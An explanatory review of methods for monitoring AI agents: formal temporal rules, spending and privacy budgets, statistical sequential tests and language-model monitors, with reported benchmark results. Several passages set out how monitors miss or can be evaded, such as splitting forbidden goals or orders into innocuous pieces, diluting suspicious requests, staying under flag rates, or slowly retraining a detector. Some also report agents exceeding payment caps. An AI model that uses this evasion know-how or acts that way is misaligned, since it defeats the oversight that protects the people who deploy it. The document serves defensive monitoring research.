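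Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, applies this idea by saying that an agent should do no more than two of three things in any one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's third item is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as placing an order.

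A company can apply such a limit by withholding one ability from the start. Or it can let the agent's history decide, as the Chinese Wall does:

`ALWAYS (send → approved OR NOT (ONCE read_private AND ONCE read_untrusted))`

Under this rule, the agent keeps all its tools and needs approval only for a message that would complete the set. That interrupts less work, but the monitor needs information on which sources are private and which are untrusted.

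These limits fit some jobs badly. The purchasing agent reads suppliers' web pages, consults the company's budget and places orders, so it does all three of the things Meta lists in almost every task. A manager would have to approve nearly everything it bought.

The limits are also designed for a particular danger, a stranger taking control of the agent. An agent that reads a confidential file and emails it to an outsider through its own bad judgement has used only two of the three abilities, so the Rule of Two would not have stopped it. A company worried about such leaks has to restrict that pair of abilities as well.

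### Budgets for things other than money

A spending cap works because dollars add up. Other harms can have a budget too if there is a unit to measure them in. The best-developed example is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 as a method for answering questions about a database while protecting the people in it.

Suppose a company lets an agent ask for total salaries but not for anyone's individual salary. The agent asks for the total for all staff, then the total for all staff except one. The difference is the omitted person's salary, although both questions were permitted.

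Differential privacy adds random noise to each answer and measures the privacy loss from that answer by a number called epsilon (ε). Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so an answer reveals very little about whether any one person is in the data. If no salary exceeds $200,000, the standard method adds noise with a typical size of $200,000 ÷ 0.1, or $2 million. This noise is small compared with a payroll of $800 million but large enough to hide any single salary.

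An agent could still ask the same question many times and average out the noise. The method prevents this by adding up the losses and limiting the total. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 have a combined loss of at most 1, which allows a factor of about 2.72. If the company caps the total at 1, the system answers ten questions and refuses the eleventh.

The sum is a proven upper limit on the loss, even if the agent chooses each question after studying the previous answers. The company therefore doesn't have to predict which questions would be revealing in combination. But once the budget runs out, it has to refuse many harmless questions. The noise would also make the answers useless for a department of 40 people, whose payroll might be about $3 million. Two agents that each have a budget of 1 can together reach a loss of 2 if they share what they learn.

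### Systems that enforce rules on agents

Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, checks a tool call before the agent can make it. Developers write rules with terms such as *Before* and *After*. One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer and found that the order belongs to them. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true, compares the proposed call with the rules and the record so far. If the call breaks a rule, the model has to generate another call.

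Every run with Agent-C complied with the rules. The design guarantees this as long as the rules are written correctly, so the effect on task completion is more informative. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. This measure favours the guarded agents somewhat, because a task that an unguarded agent completed by breaking a rule counted as a failure. The checks also increased the average task time for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, from 333 to 480 seconds.

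*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules already written in ordinary language. Many agents use "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. A skill's documentation may, for example, require the agent to validate a file before using it. VIGIL uses a language model to translate such statements into formal rules, and a solver then checks the agent's run against them. The rules can refer to particular items, so validating one file does not permit the agent to use another.

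The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. It caught 69 of those, a recall of 95.8%, and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 compliant runs, a false-positive rate of 10%. Of two systems that evaluate one action at a time, AgentSpec caught 34 of the violations and Progent caught 40. VIGIL's check took 0.27 seconds on average. Translating the rules took about four seconds more, but a company could do that in advance.

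*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system called ContrAgent. It grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work. Each of its "contracts" pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid refund limits and guarantee that the agent stays within them. If something goes wrong, the monitor can report whether the agent or the service was at fault. ContrAgent also keeps counters, so a contract can allow at most two transfers.

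In a live test on 280 customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden requests correctly blocked from 32% to 98%. The agent still completed 90% of permitted tasks, compared with 91% without a guard. Putting the rules in the agent's instructions instead blocked 94% of forbidden requests but reduced completion of permitted tasks to 64%. In another test, each ContrAgent check took about 0.16 milliseconds.

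The same contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, catching about 75% of the unsafe runs. They wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5% for the other four. They caught the smallest share of unsafe runs, 55%, for the model used in the live test, so the 98% may depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) used temporal rules both to score finished runs and to intervene in live ones. They gave seven models artificial tasks with set procedures and measured compliance as a weighted share of the rules that each run satisfied. In one version, a monitor blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it exactly. This raised compliance for five of the seven models, most of all for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 0.60 to 0.87), and lowered it slightly for the other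 two.

A stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models scored lower with it than without any guard, because they had no chance to recover from their mistakes. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping an agent midway can itself cause harm. For instance, the purchasing agent might already have bought one part of a computer system that is useless without the others.

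None of these four systems could enforce the 30-day purchasing rule without additions. VIGIL's rules can compare values but can't add them up. AgentLTL's current rules don't cover timing or resource use. ContrAgent can keep totals, but only within one session, and an agent may go through hundreds of sessions in 30 days. Agent-C comes closest, because its rules can query the data behind a tool. A company could have its purchasing database calculate the 30-day total and let Agent-C compare it with the limit.

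### Whether temporal rules beat simple ones

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether temporal rules do better than simple ones. The researchers ran existing recordings of agents through MonPoly, an established program for checking temporal rules. No agent was running during the test, so the results show what the rules would have flagged but not how an agent would have responded to being blocked.

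The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or operating a device. The rules flagged 70.1% of the harmful runs in one collection and 71.8% in another. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), which is far too many for a monitor that blocks actions automatically.

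A plain list of risky keywords would have given the same results. The problem was mostly in the logs. None of the 6,899 runs in the first collection contained an approval, and only 6 of the 483 runs in the second did. When a log never records approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. The logs also lacked real timestamps and any structured record of what each action had changed.

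The researchers therefore could not test rules with a time limit on these recordings, so they wrote their own logs. One of these rules allowed a device to be operated at most twice in any six hours. It has the same form as the purchasing rule but counts actions instead of adding up amounts. MonPoly applied it correctly, which shows that such rules can work but not how many real violations they would catch.

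Temporal rules did better when the logs contained the history they needed. In the banking tasks, one rule flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the account's records. It flagged 6 of 25 innocent runs, compared with 11 for a simpler rule that flagged every payment, but it also caught fewer of the harmful runs (70% instead of 79%). In a larger pool of 700 innocent runs from many models, it avoided flagging 75 that the simpler rule had flagged.

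At first, anyone who could add a line of text to the agent's record could get around the rule by making a new payee look familiar. The researchers fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name appeared in the results of a lookup the agent itself had made.

They propose that every log entry record twelve things:

- the time, the session and who acted;
- the tool, the action, the object and the recipient;
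- the source of the information and how far to trust it;
- any approval;
- the state of the system before and after.

The purchasing rule would also need the amount of each order, which has no field of its own on this list.

A company that wants to enforce an approval rule has to give its agent someone to ask, because better logs won't help if nobody is there to approve anything. In the first collection, the user gave one instruction at the start and then took no further part. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 customer-service runs in which a simulated user stayed in the conversation, and in 52.5% of them the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

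### Totals that nobody foresaw

People have to write these rules, so a monitor catches only the totals and combinations they foresaw. When Xiao and colleagues recalculated ContrAgent's recall as if the monitor had always read the most important fact in each run correctly, recall rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. They conclude that nearly all the remaining misses came from gaps in the rules. In the study by Kekatos and colleagues, 136 of the 483 harmful runs in the second collection ended in a kind of action that none of the five rules covered.

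VIGIL's testers looked for runs to which a written rule applied, so its 95.8% recall doesn't resolve this objection. When Li and colleagues tried VIGIL on published skills, they found gaps in the skills' documentation. One NVIDIA workflow, for example, set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting jobs to expensive computers after each failure. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. Each submission was ordinary, and VIGIL can flag the total only if somebody supplies the missing limit.

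Supporters can reply that written rules offer certainty and clear explanations. A monitor that applies a formula always gives the same verdict on the same record, and an agent can't argue its way to an exception. The monitor can also give a precise reason, which is much more useful than a suspicion score of 0.83. VIGIL identifies the call that broke the rule, and ContrAgent can tell the agent which step to take first. If an order fails the purchasing rule, the employee can learn that it would bring spending with that supplier to $18,700, over the $10,000 limit, and who can approve more.

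But the certainty covers only whether the record fits the formula, which may not match what people meant. In one VIGIL test, the language model translated a rule about bulk calendar changes but dropped the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single event.

People can overlook such errors too. Xiao and colleagues list a rule that after reading untrusted content, an agent must reconfirm before sending anything. Their formula instead requires a confirmation before the first message, regardless of what the agent has read. It would block an unconfirmed first message from an agent that had read nothing untrusted, and it would allow an agent to confirm, then read untrusted content and send a message without reconfirming.

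The record may also be incomplete. VIGIL missed a run in which a script archived a file and deleted the original without the integrity check the rules required between the two steps. Both steps happened inside the script, so the log contained only one call.

The objection is weaker for budgets than for other rules. A company can cap spending without foreseeing which purchases an agent will combine. Limits on combining abilities also cover many plans that nobody has listed. Rules help least when nobody can say in advance how much is too much. With click fraud, for example, any fixed limit on clicks would stop some honest website testers and let some fraud through.

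## Statistical tests that add up weak evidence

A monitor for click fraud doesn't need a fixed limit if it learns how honest website testers behave and measures how far each run differs from that. One very fast click doesn't prove fraud, but a run with three times the usual share of fast clicks is harder to explain as honest testing. Statistical tests add up these small differences and let a company decide in advance how many false alarms it will accept.

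### Suspicious sets with no suspicious member

Anomaly detection is the search for data that do not fit a model of normal behaviour. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, distinguish three types of anomaly:

- **Point anomaly:** One item is unusual by itself, such as a card payment far larger than the customer's normal spending.
- **Contextual anomaly:** An item is unusual only in its setting. A shopper who spends $1,000 every Christmas week would stand out by spending it in a week in July.
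- **Collective anomaly:** Related items are unusual together, though each may be normal alone. In a heart recording, a low reading is normal, but the same low reading for too long indicates an irregular heartbeat.

For the purchasing agent, a single $28,000 order would be a point anomaly, and an order for computer parts on behalf of the catering department would be a contextual one. Three orders for matching parts in one morning are a collective anomaly. Most aggregate violations are collective anomalies, because permissions already block many actions that would stand out alone. Chandola and colleagues found that most research dealt with point anomalies, and they left methods for collective anomalies out of their survey because those methods work so differently.

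### Learning which actions follow which

An early method for detecting collective anomalies came from computer security. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues monitored system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. They recorded normal runs of a program and listed which pairs of calls occurred, in what order and how far apart. They then counted the pairs in a new run that were missing from the list.

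This version of their worked example replaces system calls with a purchasing agent's actions. Suppose the only normal run is *search, read, compare, compare, search, quote, compare, order*, and the monitor looks up to three actions ahead. In a new run, the agent searches at the fourth step instead of comparing. Of the 18 pairs in the new run, 4 are missing from the list, so the mismatch rate is 22%, even though the agent has taken no unfamiliar action.

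The researchers tested the method on sendmail, a program that delivers email. Their 112 test messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the list, so normal behaviour was easy to describe. Three kinds of successful attack had mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2%.

The method would miss an attack that produced only normal sequences. It also ignores the details of each call, so if applied to purchasing, it could not distinguish three $90 orders from three $9,300 orders. Because it records only whether a pair has ever occurred, it would also miss a click-fraud run that contained familiar sequences in unusual proportions.

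### A running total of evidence

To use proportions, a monitor has to give each action a weight. Suppose a company flags every click made less than a second after the page loads, and this flags 2% of clicks in honest testing and 6% in click fraud. A flagged click is three times as likely in a fraudulent run, and an unflagged click is 0.96 times as likely (94% ÷ 98%). These numbers are likelihood ratios. If the clicks are independent, the monitor can multiply their ratios to find how much more likely the whole record is under fraud than under honest testing.

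Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying and gives the same answer. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat. A flag adds 1.0986 nats, and an unflagged click subtracts 0.0417. In an honest run the total falls by about 0.019 nats per click, while in a fraudulent run it rises on average by:

`D = 0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 ≈ 0.0267 nats per click`

The alarm threshold depends on α, the share of honest runs in which the company will accept a false alarm. Suppose α is 0.1% and the monitor raises an alarm once the record is 1,000 times as likely under fraud. Every record that triggers the alarm is then at least 1,000 times less likely in an honest run than in a fraudulent one. In fraudulent runs, the probabilities of all these records add up to at most 1, so in honest runs they add up to at most 1 in 1,000. The threshold is therefore ln(1,000), or 6.908 nats, and the average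 time to reach it is about:

`ln(1/α) ÷ D = 6.908 ÷ 0.02674 ≈ 258 clicks`

By then, a fraudulent run has about 15 flags on average, compared with about 5 in an honest run of the same length. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 160 clicks. The formula comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Khilar (2026) applies it to requests from many accounts in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

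The table shows how the detection time changes with the flag rate in fraudulent runs. The rate in honest runs stays at 2%.

| Flag rate in fraud | Nats per click | Clicks needed, α = 1% | Clicks needed, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.008 | 581 | 871 |
| 6% | 0.027 | 172 | 258 |
| 10% | 0.084 | 55 | 82 |
| 20% | 0.298 | 15 | 23 |

Improving the flag shortens detection time much more than loosening the alarm threshold does. Raising the flag rate in fraud from 6% to 20% cuts it by about 90%, while accepting ten times as many false alarms cuts it by only a third.

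Weak flags are of little use against the three-order purchase, because to reach 6.9 nats in three actions, each order would have to be about ten times as likely in a split purchase as in ordinary buying. Closeness to the $10,000 limit is much weaker evidence than that, so the company needs something stronger, such as a catalogue showing that the parts fit together.

### Wald's test and CUSUM

Wald's full test also has a lower threshold, at which the monitor stops and clears the run. If the company accepts missing 10% of fraudulent runs, this threshold is about −2.3 nats, and the monitor clears an honest run after about 120 clicks on average. If actions are independent and the flag rates are known, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer actions on average.

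Wald's test suits a run that is either bad from the start or good throughout, such as a single job from a new user. It works poorly when an agent behaves honestly for weeks and then changes, perhaps because it has read a malicious instruction. By then, the monitor may already have cleared the run. Without the lower threshold, 1,000 honest clicks would bring the total to about −19 nats, and it would then take about 960 fraudulent clicks to raise an alarm.

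CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. E. S. Page published it in 1954. In the form given in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), each new total is:

`new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + evidence from this action)`

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 6.9 nats, detection takes at most about 258 clicks on average after the change, however long the agent behaved well beforehand. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites proofs that no detector's average delay can be below a certain limit at a given false-alarm rate, and that CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become rarer.

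CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm on any agent that runs for long enough, so its threshold sets the average time between false alarms. A threshold of 6.9 nats guarantees an average of at least 1,000 honest clicks between false alarms, and in this example the average is in the tens of thousands.

Both tests can fail if the company wrongly guesses how often a fraudster's clicks are flagged. With weights designed for a 6% flag rate, the total rises on average only if more than about 3.7% of clicks are flagged. A careful fraudster with a 3% flag rate would produce 50% more flags than an honest tester, yet the total would tend to fall. According to *Many Steps into One* (2026), most earlier analyses of CUSUM with wrong assumptions covered only cases where the total still rises after the change.

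### Actions that depend on each other

The figure of 258 clicks depends on each click providing independent evidence. Agents often repeat an action after an error, or work through a list in a loop, so one cause can produce many flags. Suppose clicks come in batches of five, and the clicks in each batch are either all flagged or all unflagged. Each batch then provides only as much evidence as one independent click, so detection takes about 1,290 clicks.

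A monitor that ignores the batches is fast, but it counts each piece of evidence five times, which raises the guaranteed limit on its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 25%.

The remedy is to calculate how likely each action is given everything before it. The fifth click in a batch then adds no evidence, because the first four already determine whether it is flagged. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) measured the effect in a simulated medical trial, where a patient's condition carried over from one day to the next. A monitor that accounted for the history and each patient's treatment raised false alarms in 2% of trials, compared with 95% for one that ignored the history.

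Modelling the history of actions can also speed up detection. For example, if fast clicks follow a page reload in honest testing but follow other fast clicks in fraud, their order helps distinguish the two.

### Checking after every action

Many common statistical tests are valid only if the analyst decides in advance how much data to collect and tests it once. If an agent behaves normally throughout, a monitor that runs a separate 1% test on every batch of 100 actions still has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 50 batches.

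An e-process avoids this problem. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent is behaving normally, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In that case, the gambler can't expect to profit, whenever they stop, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of their ever reaching $1,000 to 1 in 1,000. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives the general rule of raising an alarm when the process reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm.

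The click-fraud total is the logarithm of an e-process. Each flag triples the gambler's money, and each unflagged click reduces it by about 4%. A company can therefore check the total after every click without raising the false-alarm limit. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes the same kind of check after each of an agent's tool calls, so a person can step in before the agent finishes.

Betting also helps when nobody knows the fraud rate. The gambler can divide the $1 equally among four bets, each designed for one of the fraud rates in the table. If the true rate is 6%, covering the other three rates delays detection only slightly, from 258 clicks to about 310. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a method that learns how to bet from past observations.

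*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI agents. A separate model scores each step of a run, and E-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far are if the run will end with a wrong answer than if it will end with a right one. It bases this estimate on all the scores jointly, so it does not assume they are independent. Across six data sets and three agents, it controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the alternatives the researchers tried.

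Because E-valuator estimates the ratio from examples, its threshold also has to come from examples. Its formula implies that a company needs about 3,000 known-good runs to have 95% confidence in a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. With fewer runs, the method sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm.

### A few weak signals among many runs

Suppose the company has 1,000 runs a day, perhaps 15 of them bad, and no single run provides enough evidence to raise an alarm. The bad runs would barely change an average over all the runs. Higher criticism, a test that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004 from an idea of John Tukey's, is designed for this case.

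The monitor first calculates a p-value for each run, which is the chance that a normal run would look at least as odd. If every run is normal, about 10 of the 1,000 will have p-values below 1%, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. If 25 do, the excess is 4.8 standard deviations. Higher criticism repeats this comparison at many cutoffs and keeps the largest result:

`HC = largest value of (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation`

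The company doesn't need to know how many bad runs there are or how odd they look, because the test tries many cutoffs and uses the one at which they stand out most. But taking the largest of many results makes high values more common by chance, so the company should set the alarm threshold by simulation or from past days it trusts. A website outage could also make many harmless runs look odd at once.

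Higher criticism shows that there are probably too many odd runs to be explained by chance, but not which ones are bad. In this example, about 10 of the 25 would be ordinary runs that look odd by chance. That may justify reviewing all 25, but not blocking them.

### Why most alarms can still be false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives an example in which bad cases are rarer than the purchasing company's 10 splits among 10,000 purchases. The example is a medical test, but the same numbers work for agents. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a million runs, it catches 99 of the 100 bad ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

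Axelsson then considered a small computer network that logged a million records a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He took studies of power stations and other industrial plants to suggest that operators would stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms were false.

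A running total helps because a company can keep collecting evidence until it outweighs the base rate. If one run in 10,000 is bad, a run is as likely to be bad as good once its total reaches about 9.2 nats, which takes about 344 clicks in the click-fraud example. At a threshold of 6.9 nats, only about one alarm in eleven is real. For 90% of alarms to be real, the threshold must be about 11.4 nats, or 427 clicks. This works only if the run lasts that long and the company can tolerate the harm done in the meantime.

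### Detectors tested on agent runs

Researchers have recently tested several such detectors on recorded runs of AI agents. Many report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to Forrest's. It counts how often one kind of action follows another, then measures how surprising a new run's transitions are. If the monitor has separate counts for successful and failed runs, the difference between the two surprise scores is the average per action of the log-likelihood ratio that Wald's test adds up.

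Checking only whether a run's transitions had occurred before predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. A trained classifier that used the surprise scores and other details reached 0.94 on one set of customer-service tasks and 0.89 on ATBench, a collection of 1,000 runs of which about half are unsafe.

Their early-warning monitor flagged failing programming runs about a third of the way through, with an F1 score of 0.904. (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, and the maximum is 1.) Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

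In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how much information a detector needs. Most of the attacks involved tampering with the inputs to an agent's tools, the outputs, or both. A detector given little more than tool names and response lengths had an AUROC of 0.64. The same type of detector reached 0.92 when it was also given the text of the calls and responses. The best detector caught 93% of the attacked runs and wrongly flagged 7% of the normal ones. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, it would raise more than 750 false alarms for each attack it caught.

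Zavrak also found that testing a detector on the same tasks used in training can hide its weakness. The AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because the detector had memorised which tools belonged to which task. Even the better figures may be too high. All the attacked runs came from one model, while the normal runs came from eight, so the detector may have detected attacks partly from that model's writing.

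In *Trajectory Guard* (2026), Advani found that averaging the steps of a run hides the bad steps. Methods that averaged had F1 scores no higher than 0.69, while a model that read the steps in order scored between 0.88 and 0.94. However, GPT-5 had created the bad runs by inserting one to three invalid steps into good ones, so many contained a step that looked wrong for the task. *TrajAD* (2026) also trains its detector on deliberately altered runs. Advani's model did worse on runs of more than ten steps, which is a problem because aggregate violations can take many more.

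*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests CUSUM most directly. Its monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step and adds up the prediction errors. Its advantage over a detector with no memory was 9 percentage points when a run had at most three steps left after the fault began, and 40 points when it had nine or more. This fits the detection-time formula, since the total takes time to build up. In another collection of runs, 61% of failures ended within three steps, and the monitor caught only about 5% of failures.

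Simple checks did better when someone could specify the right answer. On the same runs, Dubey's monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, while a program that recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results caught 60% and flagged no healthy runs. For a spending cap, a company should likewise add up the spending before trying anomaly detection.

These experiments cover failed tasks, tampered tools and mixed collections of unsafe behaviour. None tests aggregate violations separately, so their recall figures may not apply to an agent that completes its task through permitted steps but exceeds its mandate.

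### When normal behaviour changes

All these tests compare a run with a description of normal behaviour, which can go out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible causes, including changes in users' requests, the model, its tools and its safety policies. In the click-fraud example, if a faster browser raised the flag rate in honest testing from 2% to 4%, the total would rise even in honest runs, and a typical honest run would trigger an alarm after about 1,750 clicks. An e-process doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers only the normal behaviour the company described.

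Dubey found that a monitor could fail when the agent's model changed. A monitor trained on runs of Qwen 2.5 wrongly flagged 75% of healthy runs by Llama 3.1, with an AUROC of 0.53. When it was trained on Llama's own runs, its AUROC was 0.89. Cho and colleagues' detectors transferred better between models, with an average AUROC of 0.79 on a new model compared with 0.88 on the original. Their method mainly records the sequence of actions, which seems to depend more on the available tools than on the model. Dubey's monitor also used finer details, such as the wording of each step.

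Constantly relearning what is normal creates a different weakness, because, as Axelsson warned, an attacker could gradually train a detector to classify an attack as normal. A monitor can also adapt too quickly without any attacker. Dubey's monitor missed slow drift away from the agent's goal because each step was easy to predict from the steps just before it. A company can reduce both risks by keeping a fixed set of reviewed runs for comparison and replacing it only after a known change, such as a new model.

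### Unusual does not mean forbidden

The main objection to anomaly detection is that unusual behavior can be harmless. An agent may act unusually because it has an unusual job, has found a better method or is recovering from an error. In Forrest's experiments, a harmless mistake that made two email accounts forward messages to each other had a mismatch rate of 1.8%, six times that of the least visible attack. Most of the bank accounts that Project Hertha's anomaly detectors flagged were innocent too.

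A company can partly address this by choosing flags that relate to the mandate. An order just under the approval limit, soon after a manager refused a larger one, is much better evidence of a split order than a purchase at an odd hour. If the company has examples of real violations, it can also estimate how common each flag is in bad runs, which the likelihood ratio requires. A detector trained only on normal runs can't make that estimate, so it has to treat anything unusual as suspicious. Its alarms are better for deciding what to review first than for blocking an agent.

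Forbidden behaviour can also be common. A detector that learned from the *EAIR* runs, most of which exceeded the payment cap, would treat overspending as normal and might flag the few runs that stayed within the cap.

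## Language models that review a whole record

A statistical detector can show that a run is unusual, but not what the agent was trying to achieve. A language model can read the record and judge the purpose of many actions together, without anyone writing a rule for that combination in advance. It could work out from the purchasing agent's record that a manager refused a $28,000 computer system at 10 a.m., that the agent placed three smaller orders within the hour, and that the three parts fit together.

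AI companies already use language models to review their own agents' records. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how a separate model reads transcripts of the agents' work and flags suspicious activity for human reviewers to examine. The main design choice is whether the model reads the whole record, summaries of it, or a selection from it.

### Summarising each interaction, then the summaries

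In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. The company already used classifiers, which score each interaction for harm, but a click farm can consist entirely of interactions with low scores. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues described the method that Anthropic had added to deal with such cases, called hierarchical summarisation. It has four steps:

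1. A model summarises each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) as well as images. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and covers what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads up to several hundred of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites typical interactions.
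3. The model also assigns the user's activity to a tier of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions.
4. Human reviewers read the most worrying reports and check them against the original interactions. If they confirm a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

The instructions also tell the model to flag obviously harmful activity that no definition covers, which is an advantage over formal rules. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions had not mentioned.

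Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries sufficiently accurate for judging harm and 98% sufficiently complete, meaning one of the top two grades on a four-point scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the summaries, so current models may well do better.

Sumers and colleagues give no recall or false-positive rate for the reports on whole users, which would be the ones to reveal a click farm. They call these reports highly reliable and mention measuring the harm tiers against human judgements. Reviewers opened the original interactions only if they agreed that the report suggested a violation, so they could find false alarms but not users whose reports wrongly looked harmless. The worst real behaviour the team describes is a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They use the click farm as a motivating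 example and don't report detecting one.

The completeness rating is also less reassuring for aggregate violations, because someone who rates one interaction can't know which details will matter later. For example, "The user ordered a computer part for $9,400" is a complete summary of one order, but without the part number, the model that reads the summaries can't tell that three such parts belong to one system. A company can reduce this problem by having a program copy certain fields exactly, such as the item, seller, amount and approval, and leaving the rest to the summariser.

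### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor against decomposition attacks, in which a user splits up a forbidden goal. The monitor keeps selected requests instead of summaries.

The researchers began with published questions about hazardous biology that leading models readily answer. GPT-4.1 rewrote these into more dangerous questions, and the researchers kept 50 that safety-trained models refused and weaker models usually got wrong. A small model then split both the refused and the answered questions into smaller ones. The detector had to identify whether each smaller question came from a refused question or an answered one.

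The researchers report results as AUC (also called AUROC), where random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a small model built to classify unsafe text, scored only 0.60 on single pieces and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer the whole forbidden question. After training on a fifth of the study's examples, it scored 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreaks. Real defenders would rarely have examples of an attacker's exact method to train on.

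The researchers next judged users instead of individual requests. They built a buffer that keeps the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores from a user's history of up to 400. A model reads those 30 together and classifies the user. The buffer selects requests by suspicion score because an attacker could push harmful requests out of a buffer of recent ones by asking enough innocent questions.

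This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger model, Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. Connecting the requests seems to take a more capable model than scoring them one by one does.

A detector with an AUC of 0.86 would still miss many attackers in practice. If the scores of attackers and innocent users follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 60% of attackers when it flags 10% of innocent users, and about 21% if the company can accept flagging only 1%. For an AUC of 0.60, the figures are 18% and 2%. The buffer improves detection, but not enough to justify blocking users automatically.

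Adding many innocent requests still weakened the result, significantly raising false positives for every classifier in the study. A rough calculation shows why, again assuming bell curves and the trained classifier's AUC of 0.76. If 40 of a user's 400 requests are harmful, the buffer of 30 will contain about 11 of them, compared with about 3 in the latest 30 requests. But if only 4 of the 400 are harmful, the buffer will contain about one, and the model will have no other harmful request to connect it to.

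The harmless requests in the test also concerned hazardous biology, so separating attackers from ordinary users should be easier than in the test, though separating them from biologists may not be. The researchers simulated each user by drawing requests at random, so the test may reward noticing a generally suspicious history more than piecing together one plan. The test also assumes that each attacker uses a single account, so its results may not apply to attackers who use several.

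### Monitoring agents that use a computer

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on agents that carried out harmful tasks. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 tasks, such as disabling a firewall or creating a hidden account. Agents attempted these on an isolated test computer. Nine models acted as agents and four as monitors. The monitor gave a verdict at each step, and a single flag counted as a detection.

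When the monitors had the user's instruction and the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, they caught 77% of the harmful tasks on average. They caught about 94% of a second set of 52 harmful requests, such as writing fake news, which usually need only one response. Tian and colleagues suggest that the computer tasks were harder to monitor because the agent's purpose was spread over several steps.

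Monitors that were given only the actions caught about 65% of the computer tasks. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the second leaves out tasks that the agent refused before doing anything. In one example, an agent copied some pictures into a folder called "upload". From the actions alone, this could have been a backup, but the agent's instruction and reasoning showed that it was copying the pictures secretly so that someone could steal them later.

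Tian and colleagues also tried Anthropic's two-stage summaries, which improved detection by up to 13% over a monitor that was given the agent's reasoning. This is the best independent evidence for the method, but the comparison covered only two monitors and one agent.

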